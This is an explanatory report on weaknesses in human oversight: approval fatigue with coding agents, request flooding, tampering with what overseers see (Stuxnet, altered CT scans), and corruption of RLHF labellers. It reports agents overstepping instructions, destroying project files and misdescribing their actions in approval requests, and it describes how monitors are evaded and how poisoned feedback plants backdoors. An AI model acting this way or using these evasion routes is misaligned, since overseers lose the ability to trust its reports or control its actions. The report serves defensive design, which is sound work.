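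The contractor was protecting a login rather than overseeing an AI system, but an agent's approval request works in much the same way. The attacker could ask again after each refusal and needed only one acceptance, so they didn't have to create a backlog. If a person wrongly accepts 2% of such requests and each decision is independent, at least one of 50 requests will succeed about 64% of the time. In practice the chance probably changes as the requests continue, because the person may tire and give in, or become suspicious and report them. Uber doesn't say why the contractor finally accepted. Weariness is the obvious guess, but a mistaken tap would also fit the account.

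### Approval requests from AI agents

Coding agents can produce approval requests faster than anyone can read them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports in which such agents misused their file access or had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both categories.

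Most of these failures therefore came from switching the check off. In one case, a user disabled delete protection so an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Review failures were a less common cause than mistakes by the model (168 reports) or failures of the software around it (218). The figures also can't measure how often review fails in general, because people seldom post about refusing a bad command.

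In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they use coding agents. The survey, published in November, found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

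Knowing about the risks of agents did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, and a quick approval can be sensible when the command is familiar and harmless. Wu and colleagues also did not measure how many requests each developer received, and they leave the effect of volume as a hypothesis for later work.

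In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. The company's automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but those who got through 50 requests may also have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

### Fatigue that an attacker induces

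The fatigue in these studies came from badly tuned alarms and software that requests approval too often, not from attackers. An attacker could cause the same fatigue on purpose, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists this possibility under *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, but there is much less evidence for it. The attack on Uber is a documented case, but it involved no AI. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) showed that fabricated threat reports can fool the classifiers that sort such reports for analysts. The study measured the effect on software rather than on people, and it notes that organisations rarely disclose confirmed cases.

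Other evidence comes from simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of requests and then gets worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − capacity), but never below 0.2

Turan applied a model in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards. The test used 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to classify. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. With the best setting, the system sent 64% of actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

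Turan then simulated a flood in which one harmful action arrived after many harmless ones. A cautious system, which sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, let the harmful one through 40% of the time once there were 50 harmless ones. A system that sent only 26% of them began to let the harmful action through when there were about 100.

Turan assumed that reviewers tire and did not fit the curve to data from real people, so the model is not evidence that they do. It does explain why asking reviewers about everything could be less safe than asking them about some things. A real flood might be more effective than the model suggests, because the attacker can time it for when staff are busiest, or less effective, because a sudden burst of requests is more suspicious than a slow build-up of nuisance alarms.

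### Reducing the load

A defender can limit how many items any one source, such as an agent, a sensor or an account, sends to a person. In the queue example, suppose the 10 extra items an hour all come from one source and the limit is 4. Arrivals then stay at 29 an hour, which the reviewer can clear, though slowly. An attacker who controls three sources could still add 12 an hour. A real emergency can also produce a burst of alarms from one place, so the system should record the items it holds back and alert someone when a source reaches its limit.

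In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) were able to measure flooding on seven agent platforms, and found that none of them limited it within a run. In their simulations, a set of limits that included a lockout after repeated refusals cut the success rate of floods from 100% to between 45% and 60%. The exact figures mean little because the simulated approver's error rates were assumptions. But some floods still succeeded for a reason that applies generally, which is that each request that gets past the limits is another chance for the person to make a mistake. In the login example, a lockout after three refusals would cut the attacker's chance of success from 64% to about 6%, but it would also let an attacker lock out a legitimate user, who would then need another way back in.

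Grouping shows related items as one. If the 400 induced alarms have the same cause and the system merges them, the share of real alarms returns to about 8%. But a group of harmless alarms can hide a real one, so the analyst needs to see quickly what is unusual within each group.

A risk-based threshold sends a person only the items above a certain risk score, so the score has to be accurate. The AI scorer in Turan's test could catch every dangerous action only by also sending almost every harmless one for review. *Cutting the Fuse* points out that tools that rank security alerts by how unusual an event looks often struggle with intruders who use a system's own legitimate commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent freely read files and edit those inside the project, and has a second model judge riskier actions. In an early test, this check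 blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

Another way to ask less often is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment where its commands can do only limited damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced requests by 84%, and warns that it works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. A developer can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, though they may reject them because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

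The remaining requests can include more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A request to send the auditor a report looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the report from raw invoices. The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 simulated requests in one of four formats.

 

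The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a bare prompt, 32.5% when shown a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2% when shown a display that connected those steps to their combined effect. The difference between the log and the connected display could be due to chance, but both worked much better than the bare prompt. Approval of harmless requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

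The better display also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. A reviewer working without a break could judge about 220 bare requests an hour but only 108 informative ones, so a system that adds information without cutting the number of requests may lengthen the queue. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and the session lasted about 20 minutes, so the volunteers didn't have to spot rare unsafe requests or review them through a long day. The extra information also has to be true, since an attacker may try to make a request misdescribe the action.

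If an agent's actions can be undone, it doesn't need to ask for approval before many of them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On routine tasks, users had to step in 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for the same agent without the system. But nobody can undo a leak, and leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in the reports they studied. The final review can also become a long list of changes that a tired user accepts all at once.

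The system also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. Zhong and colleagues' file system refuses access if a request times out. Anthropic's agent stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts down if there is nobody to ask. Refusing by default stops a flood of requests from forcing an action through, but an attacker who only wants to halt the work still succeeds. Some jobs have no harmless default. A hospital can't safely treat an unread head scan as either clear or bleeding, so it needs a second radiologist on call for when the queue is full.

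### Whether fewer requests mean fewer catches

A person can't refuse an action they never see, so reducing the number of approval requests could help an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of these unwanted ones. A second group decided on only 10, because an AI had already approved eight harmless ones. This group still saw all seven unwanted actions but blocked only 53.9% of them.

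A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received about 11 requests each and blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Most of their rules were "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about.

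These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically become more careful when they receive fewer requests. They are weaker evidence about fatigue, because participants spent only about two minutes on the decisions. Some participants may also have been happy to have a lounge pass. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, so the comparison with that group was not fully randomized.

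Cutting requests helps if reviewers then catch a larger share of all dangerous actions. That share is the fraction of dangerous actions that still reach the reviewer, multiplied by the fraction of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose reviewers catch 5% of dangerous actions when overloaded and 17% when fresh, as in Anthropic's study. Cutting requests then helps if at least 30% of the dangerous actions still reach them. If reviewers are no more careful with fewer requests, as in Yan's experiment, every dangerous action that the filter allows without review is one they might have caught.

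Human review may add little if the filter can block actions itself. In Anthropic's study, the automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Adding their review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful expert might catch many more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

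Systems can still log actions that no longer need approval, and reviewers can check a random sample without interrupting the work. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. Reviewers can find an attack in a log only after it has happened, so logging without prior approval suits reversible actions. Sending out confidential data or deleting the only copy of a file still needs approval beforehand.

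## Changing what the overseer sees

An overseer often sees only a representation of what they are judging, as when a radiologist looks at an image of a brain or a developer reads a description of a command. The display path is the series of steps between the true state of a system and what appears on the screen. An attacker who alters one of these steps can mislead even a rested, careful and well-trained overseer, who then makes a decision that would be sensible if the display were accurate.

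### The display path step by step

In a hospital that uses AI to screen head scans, the true state is the condition of the patient's brain. A scanner records it as an image file. The AI reads the file and reports whether it shows a bleed. Other software formats the report, for example by placing the scan in a reading list, and a workstation displays the list and the image.

| Step | What an attacker could alter | What the radiologist would wrongly believe | Independent evidence |
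|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Which patient goes into the scanner | The scan shows the patient named on it | An identity check at the scanner, or the patient's earlier scans |
| Recorded data | The image file | The brain is healthy | A signature made by the scanner, a repeat scan, or the patient's symptoms |
| AI's reading or summary | The model, or the material it reads | The software checked for a bleed and found none | The original image, read without the AI's result |
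| Formatting | The order of the list, a label, a unit, or where a long message is cut off | The case is routine | The AI's stored result, opened in different software |
| Screen | The viewing software or the workstation | The image on the screen is the one in storage | The same file on a separate device |

Each check in the last column works because its evidence doesn't pass through the step the attacker altered. A second radiologist who opens a tampered file will see the same healthy brain as the first, and a second AI will read the same false data. But an attacker on the hospital's network can't change the patient's symptoms, such as being unable to move one arm. Those symptoms give a doctor a reason to order another scan, though they don't show what the first one should have looked like.

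The step also determines which remedy can work. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes between a model that misreads a real image and an image that is synthetic. A radiologist can correct a misreading by looking at the image, but if the image is synthetic, looking more carefully may only make the radiologist more confident in the wrong answer.

### False readings at Natanz

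Stuxnet, the best-known attack on what operators see, involved no AI. It was malicious software that targeted industrial controllers, the small computers that run valves and motors. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, concluded that it was designed to reprogram these controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operator. Its apparent target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges separated one form of uranium from another.

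The centrifuges were an old, unreliable design. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran kept the plant running with a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge and released excess gas pressure. A monitoring screen showed each running centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot. Grey dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs from 2008.

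Langner found two attack routines in Stuxnet. The more complex one took over the controllers of the protection system and tried to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure. The security company Symantec found that this code recorded the system's values during normal operation and replayed them during an attack so that operators would not know anything was wrong. The recording lasted 21 seconds and played in a loop. Alarm software that relied on the same values would have stayed silent too.

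The code also blocked changes to the valves, so even an operator who realised what was happening would have had trouble stopping it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the attack removed both the operators' knowledge of the situation and their power to intervene.

The simpler routine changed the speed of the centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that the routine sped them up for 15 minutes, returned them to normal, waited about 27 days and then slowed them down for 50 minutes. The routine also switched off the warnings that should have alerted operators to the change.

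Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the largest number it had installed. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not prove it. Langner notes that nobody outside the plant knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. Analysts can therefore be fairly sure what the code was built to do but much less sure how many centrifuges broke while operators saw false readings.

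A pressure gauge wired separately from the infected controllers could have exposed the replay, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020) recommends such separate channels. Staff at the plant did have some independent evidence, since they could count broken centrifuges without relying on the screen. But officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. When equipment breaks that often, a broken machine is weak evidence of an attack. Defenders need to know what is normal before they can use independent evidence to detect an attack.

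### Tampered CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used AI to add lung cancers to some CT scans and remove them from others, to test whether doctors would notice. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty scans had cancers added, 30 had cancers removed, and 20 were unaltered.

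The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added cancers and judged 94% of those with removed cancers to be healthy. They made almost no mistakes on the genuine scans, so poor reading can't explain the result. They agreed that about a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist noticed noise in one altered area, and nobody reported anything else unusual.

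The researchers also tested a screening model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. They report that it misdiagnosed every tampered patient, although their detailed results show that it caught 4 of the 30 patients whose cancers had been erased from their scans. Either way, a hospital could not have used this model as an independent check on its radiologists, because both relied on the same altered scans.

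Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had cancer added and 87% of those whose scans had cancer removed. These percentages are imprecise because they come from 9 and 13 mistakes in 15 readings each. The paper also gives averages of 70% and 90%, which match the result of counting the AI as a fourth reader that was always wrong.

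The warning helped more with added cancers, probably because an added cancer gives the radiologist something to examine, while a removed one leaves what looks like an ordinary lung. Radiologists who were warned also suspected some genuine scans and had little confidence in their judgements. Mirsky and colleagues think a radiologist who expects to be wrong may decide not to report a suspicion.

The radiologists in the experiment lacked evidence that a treating doctor might have, such as blood tests or a scan from the year before. But doctors sometimes treat a patient based on a scan alone. The researchers also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network during a security test, so the access they assumed an attacker would have was realistic in at least one hospital.

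Later studies have mostly tested whether radiologists can recognise X-rays that AI has generated from scratch or from another image. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) reports a study of 17 radiologists from six countries. They first rated the technical quality of a set of images. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy, and those with more years of experience did no better.

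*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found lower detection rates with newer image models. Four radiologists identified 45% of the synthetic X-rays overall, but only 34% of those generated from a real X-ray of a healthy person, which more closely resembles tampering. They also judged 7.6% of the real X-rays to be fake.

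That false alarm rate would make a radiologist's suspicion almost useless in daily practice. If one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, a radiologist with these error rates would wrongly suspect about 760 genuine images and would probably still miss the fake one. Training may help, since one of Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists learned to spot a pattern that revealed several fakes, but future image models may not leave the same pattern.

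A computer can detect tampering much more reliably if the hospital prepares for it. The RSNA release recommends attaching a cryptographic signature when the scanner captures an image. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a code from the image, and the viewing software checks that the code still matches. Changing the image makes the check fail, however realistic the result looks. Encrypting scans in transit also stops someone on the network from reading or usefully altering them, but Mirsky and colleagues found that hospitals commonly left this internal traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment couldn't support encryption.

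A signature protects a scan only between the scanner and the software that checks the signature. It can't reveal that the wrong patient was in the scanner, and someone who controls the workstation could show a false image with a message that the signature is valid. A hospital therefore still needs to recheck a scan that conflicts with the patient's symptoms.

### When the AI describes its own work

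A coding agent may propose an action, write the approval request for it and later summarise what it did. If reviewers see only the request and the summary, the agent controls both the work and the evidence about it, and so does an attacker who steers the agent.

Summaries can leave out a failed test or an awkward finding. Citations can lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim. The description in an approval request may be wrong when the person reads it, or the action may change after they approve it. According to Kodathala and colleagues, research in 2025 and 2026 showed that both kinds of mismatch occur in deployed agents.

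For summaries and citations, the main defence is to let the overseer see the original without relying on the AI. The viewing software can fetch a cited passage itself and show it beside the claim. The system that runs the commands can supply the record of which ones ran. Hossain and colleagues apply this principle to approval requests by linking each statement to recorded events and marking where evidence is missing.

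A link to the original is not enough, because in a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

### Binding an approval to the exact effect

An approval is bound to an effect if it permits only one fully specified action. Payment companies in Europe already work under a similar rule. When someone approves a remote payment, the approval code must be tied to the amount and payee that the person saw, and changing either makes the code invalid.

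Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU that does this for AI agents. It works in four steps:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't alter.
2. The gateway writes out the action in a standard form, including every recipient, amount and file, and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of these details change.
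3. The gateway shows the action to the user. If the user approves, their phone signs a code that incorporates the digest.
4. The gateway runs its own stored copy of the action once. If the agent sends different details, the gateway refuses.

In October 2026 the researchers reported 27,108 scripted trials that compared ASU with other ways of asking for approval. The approvers were programs with assumed habits and error rates, not people. In the main comparison, four kinds of attack that act after approval always succeeded when the user had approved a whole session and never succeeded against ASU.

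Most of this protection comes from the design, because the gateway cannot run an action that differs from the approved one. But ASU also lets users approve similar actions in advance, within limits. With this option, a simulated approver who often clicked without reading let through 70% of the attacks that tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient, compared with 30% under a design without it. An organisation could reserve advance approval for actions it can undo.

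Many existing tools lack this protection. The researchers could test binding in eight approval mechanisms from software that developers use to build agents. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval. Developers can close some of these gaps by adding their own checks, but a default approval step may not ensure that the action the agent takes is the one the reviewer approved.

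Kodathala and colleagues also used software for checking security protocols to prove that, under stated assumptions, ASU runs only actions that the user has approved. One assumption is that the user decides from the gateway's description and ignores the agent's explanation. Without this assumption, the proof fails, because the user may sign an accurate record of an action they have misunderstood.

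### Drawing the request with a trusted component

In trusted rendering, a program outside the agent's control builds the approval request from the details of the action. The agent may add an explanation, but the program marks it as untrusted or leaves it out.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent prepares a message that would also go to a stranger. The agent's approval request lists only the boss, while the trusted request lists both recipients. Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the agent's version and refused the trusted one.

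Across 23 harmful requests, the models caught 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted request. Seeing the trusted request also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals happened because the test messages contained placeholder text where a real message would have had a report. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. These results are useful to companies that already use models as approvers, but they don't show how well people would do.

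The researchers simulated the people who approve the agent's actions. They took 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted malicious one from AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing agents against hidden instructions, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. When the approver saw the agent's own description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the system's policy allowed without approval. But the simulated approver compared every detail of the request with the task, which makes it more careful than real people are.

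A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one was on the screen. It let 54% of the attacks through even with the trusted request, but 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. The explanation made almost no difference to the language models' decisions. The researchers didn't test whether real people behave more like this approver or the language models. In the meantime, hiding the explanation until the user asks for it, as ASU does, seems a sensible default.

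Trusted requests also need to be complete. Another simulated approver missed 20% of attacks when the display showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed the full request, because the harmful detail was often in a part that the shorter display left out. But more detail takes longer to read, so a designer can put the recipients, amounts and files first and let the reviewer open the rest.

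These tests found no measurable difference between using the phone and showing a trusted request on the agent's own computer, apart from one caused by the advance approvals. But the tests didn't include an attacker who controlled that computer's screen, which is when a separate device should help. The phone also produces a signed record that someone else can check later. A company whose agents make large payments may want that protection, but a developer approving small changes to a test project probably doesn't need it.

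### Judging a series of actions

An approval request can describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. For example, an agent may have built an auditor's report from raw invoices that the user wanted to withhold. Binding and trusted rendering can both work correctly, and the auditor will still receive the invoices.

Hossain and colleagues' remedy, published in November 2026, is consequence-based approval. A monitor records what the agent's tools did, without relying on the agent's account, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. When the agent asks to send a file, the monitor traces the contents to their sources and shows the reviewer the combined effect next to the user's original instruction. The reviewer then decides whether the action breaks that instruction.

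People in this experiment approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a bare prompt, and the consequence display cut that rate by more than half. Volunteers whose prompt added the exact details of the pending action, but none of its history, approved 43.3%. Accurate details of a single action seemed to help, but the history seemed to matter as well.

The display's advantage over a full log of the agent's steps is less certain. After adjustment, the display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The display did save about five seconds per decision. An organisation that can't build such a monitor could get much of the benefit from a good log.

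The volunteers always saw correct statements, but a real monitor has to find the consequences itself. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 harmful and 120 harmless situations. It detected 89% of the harmful ones and raised five false alarms. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when the records were complete, but 64% when they were incomplete.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking a person. One agent had carried out an unsafe action in 52 of 120 runs, and automatic blocking reduced this to 6. For another agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Both agents used small language models, so the figures may not hold for stronger ones.

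A monitor that makes mistakes could create a new kind of over-reliance. Reviewers have good reason to trust a statement from a system that is independent of the agent, and the study did not test whether they would notice a false one. Attackers therefore have a reason to alter the records behind the statement, so a defender should store them where neither the agent nor anyone who can steer it can change them.

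### What a faithful display cannot fix

A person can see the true action and still not understand it. Volunteers using the consequence display got about 18% of the comprehension questions wrong. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence display. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the request showed the command.

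*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, studied the related problem of dark patterns, which are designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make. An example is a box already ticked to share personal data. The information is often on the page, but the layout or wording makes it harder to notice or understand. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone on websites with dark patterns. They also watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing eight other tasks. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

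On 10 of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. The share who avoided it rose from 33% to 80% for boxes ticked in advance, but only from 20% to 33% for information disguised as unimportant. About 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

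The agent was partly responsible for the successes. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were also the hardest for overseers, who often let the agent continue and avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the design.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Many avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Participants lost nothing by stopping in the experiment, but someone who needs to book a flight may be less willing to stop.

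These participants wanted to know the agent's reasons, but the agent's explanation is the part of an approval request that an attacker can most easily falsify. Tang and colleagues suggest showing which parts of a page the agent inspected and which options it considered. A trusted program could record much of this without relying on the agent's account. The agent could also offer several options and ask the user to choose, which would make the alternatives harder to overlook.

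Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block clear violations and people judge the cases where evidence is missing. Each request for review should then state exactly what is missing. The reviewer also needs to know enough to act on it. A warning that a scan's signature has failed does little for a patient if the radiologist doesn't know what the signature proves, whom to call, or how to get a new scan in time.

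## Deceiving, bribing or pressuring labellers and content reviewers

An accurate display doesn't help if someone has bribed or threatened the person reading it. Labellers and content moderators are especially vulnerable because many work for contractors on low wages, and outsiders have a lot to gain from their decisions. An attacker who controls one moderator may be able to get a banned video restored, and one who controls enough labellers can change what a model learns.

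### How labelling and moderation work

Many AI companies get their labels from outside the company. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes paid labellers who work inside managed production systems, often through crowdwork platforms or contractors. In a common task, the labeller reads a question and two model answers, then follows written guidelines to record which answer is better. Some employers pay by the task, which rewards speed. To check quality, a company can give the same item to several people and compare their answers, or mix in items whose correct answers it already knows.

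Some datasets have much weaker checks. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a public dataset from Anthropic in which the person who wrote each prompt also chose the better answer. Anthropic got good results this way, but no second person could have noticed a dishonest choice.

Meta used a Kenyan contractor, Sama, to moderate Facebook posts and later switched to another, Majorel. Moderators apply the platform's rules even when they disagree with them. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024), a supervisor of dozens of moderators said in a sworn statement that she kept having to review hateful posts that her team could not remove because they technically broke no rule. Outsiders who learn the rules can write posts that narrowly comply with them. Because moderators work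 for the contractor, their warnings may also never reach anyone at Meta.

### Four ways to corrupt a judgement

An attacker can deceive an honest worker, buy one, threaten one, or join the workforce under a false identity.

Labellers can be easy to deceive. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per worker, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One worker praised a swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

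The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so the workers had to rely on memory. Still, the result suggests that asking labellers to confirm a choice gives little protection if an attacker has altered it. Showing both answers again, with the recorded choice marked, would probably work better, though Wu did not test this.

A bribed overseer no longer intends to do the job properly, while a coerced one may still intend to but isn't free to act on it. A threatened worker may therefore want help and will ask for it if asking is safe, but a bribed worker has a strong reason to hide what happened.

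An adversary who joins the workforce under a false name doesn't need to bribe anyone and has time to earn trust. Remote work through several layers of contractors probably makes this easier, because the company that uses the labels may never meet the people who produce them.

Attackers can also influence moderators' decisions without corrupting anyone, by coordinating reports and appeals. Overseers rely on user reports to find problems, and anyone with an account can usually file one. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts they review. A group that reports 200 harmless posts by a journalist would get about 10 removed. A group can also appeal every removal of its own posts. If moderators wrongly grant 5% of 1,000 such appeals, 50 banned posts return.

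The damage could be greater if moderators treat many reports as evidence that a post is harmful. A platform can merge all reports about a post into one review, hide the number of reports from the moderator, and refuse to reopen a decision without new information. As with alarms, a burst of reports may mean a real emergency, so the number should still affect how soon someone looks at the post.

### Voting and agreement checks

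Companies can limit the influence of a bad labeller by letting several people vote. Suppose three labellers judge each item, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, or 97.2%

Suppose three labellers vote on each item, and an honest labeller is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If one of the three always answers wrongly, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 81% of the time. A single honest labeller would do better. If two of the three collude to give the wrong answer, the majority is wrong on every item they target.

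| Labellers per item | All honest | One always wrong | Two collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | n/a |
| 3 | 97.2% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 72.9% |

Having five people vote on each item protects fairly well against two colluders, but it means paying five people per item. Voting also helps less in practice, because a confusing item can mislead several honest people in the same way.

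Companies can look for bad workers by measuring how often each one agrees with the others. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and honest labellers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A careless worker who picks at random will agree with them on 50%, so the company can soon spot that worker.

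A colluder is much harder to spot. Suppose a colluder is as accurate as everyone else on 98% of items and lies on the other 2%. They agree with an honest labeller about 80.6% of the time. Over 500 shared items, chance alone could easily explain the difference between that rate and the rate for two honest labellers. The check can even flag the wrong person, because two colluders agree with each other on a targeted item and the honest labeller appears to be wrong.

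Dishonest workers are harder to detect in real labelling than in this example. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset are noisy. The people in Wu's experiment matched that dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

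Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that for 18.6% of prompts, excluding the least consistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Whoever sets such a filter has considerable power over the result, so a company needs to protect the filter as well as the labels.

### How a false label changes a model

Companies use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well while staying close to its earlier behaviour. A false label changes the reward model's scores and so affects answers that no person judges.

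The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose ten people compare two answers and nine prefer A. The formula fits best when A scores 2.2 points more than B. If one of those nine had falsely chosen B, the best-fitting gap would be 1.4 points, more than a third smaller. The reward model would still rank A above B, so a test that only counts correct rankings would not detect the change.

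Wu found the same pattern when training reward models on randomly swapped labels. The average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% were wrong for a larger one. With 10% of labels wrong, ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a routine quality check would probably miss.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, the signal nearly disappeared if the swaps were on the closest comparisons, but remained largely intact if they were on the clearest ones. A dishonest labeller can also defend a false answer most easily on a close comparison.

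### How many false labels an attacker needs

Planting one specific behaviour in a model can take far fewer false labels than making the model worse in general. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr simulated a labeller who tried to plant a backdoor in LLaMA-2 models, so that a secret trigger would make them answer harmful requests. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, a little over 200, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

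The language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in it when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were false. Rando and Tramèr needed only 3% when they trained the model for longer or limited the attack to one topic, though the longer training produced a weaker backdoor. The models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same share.

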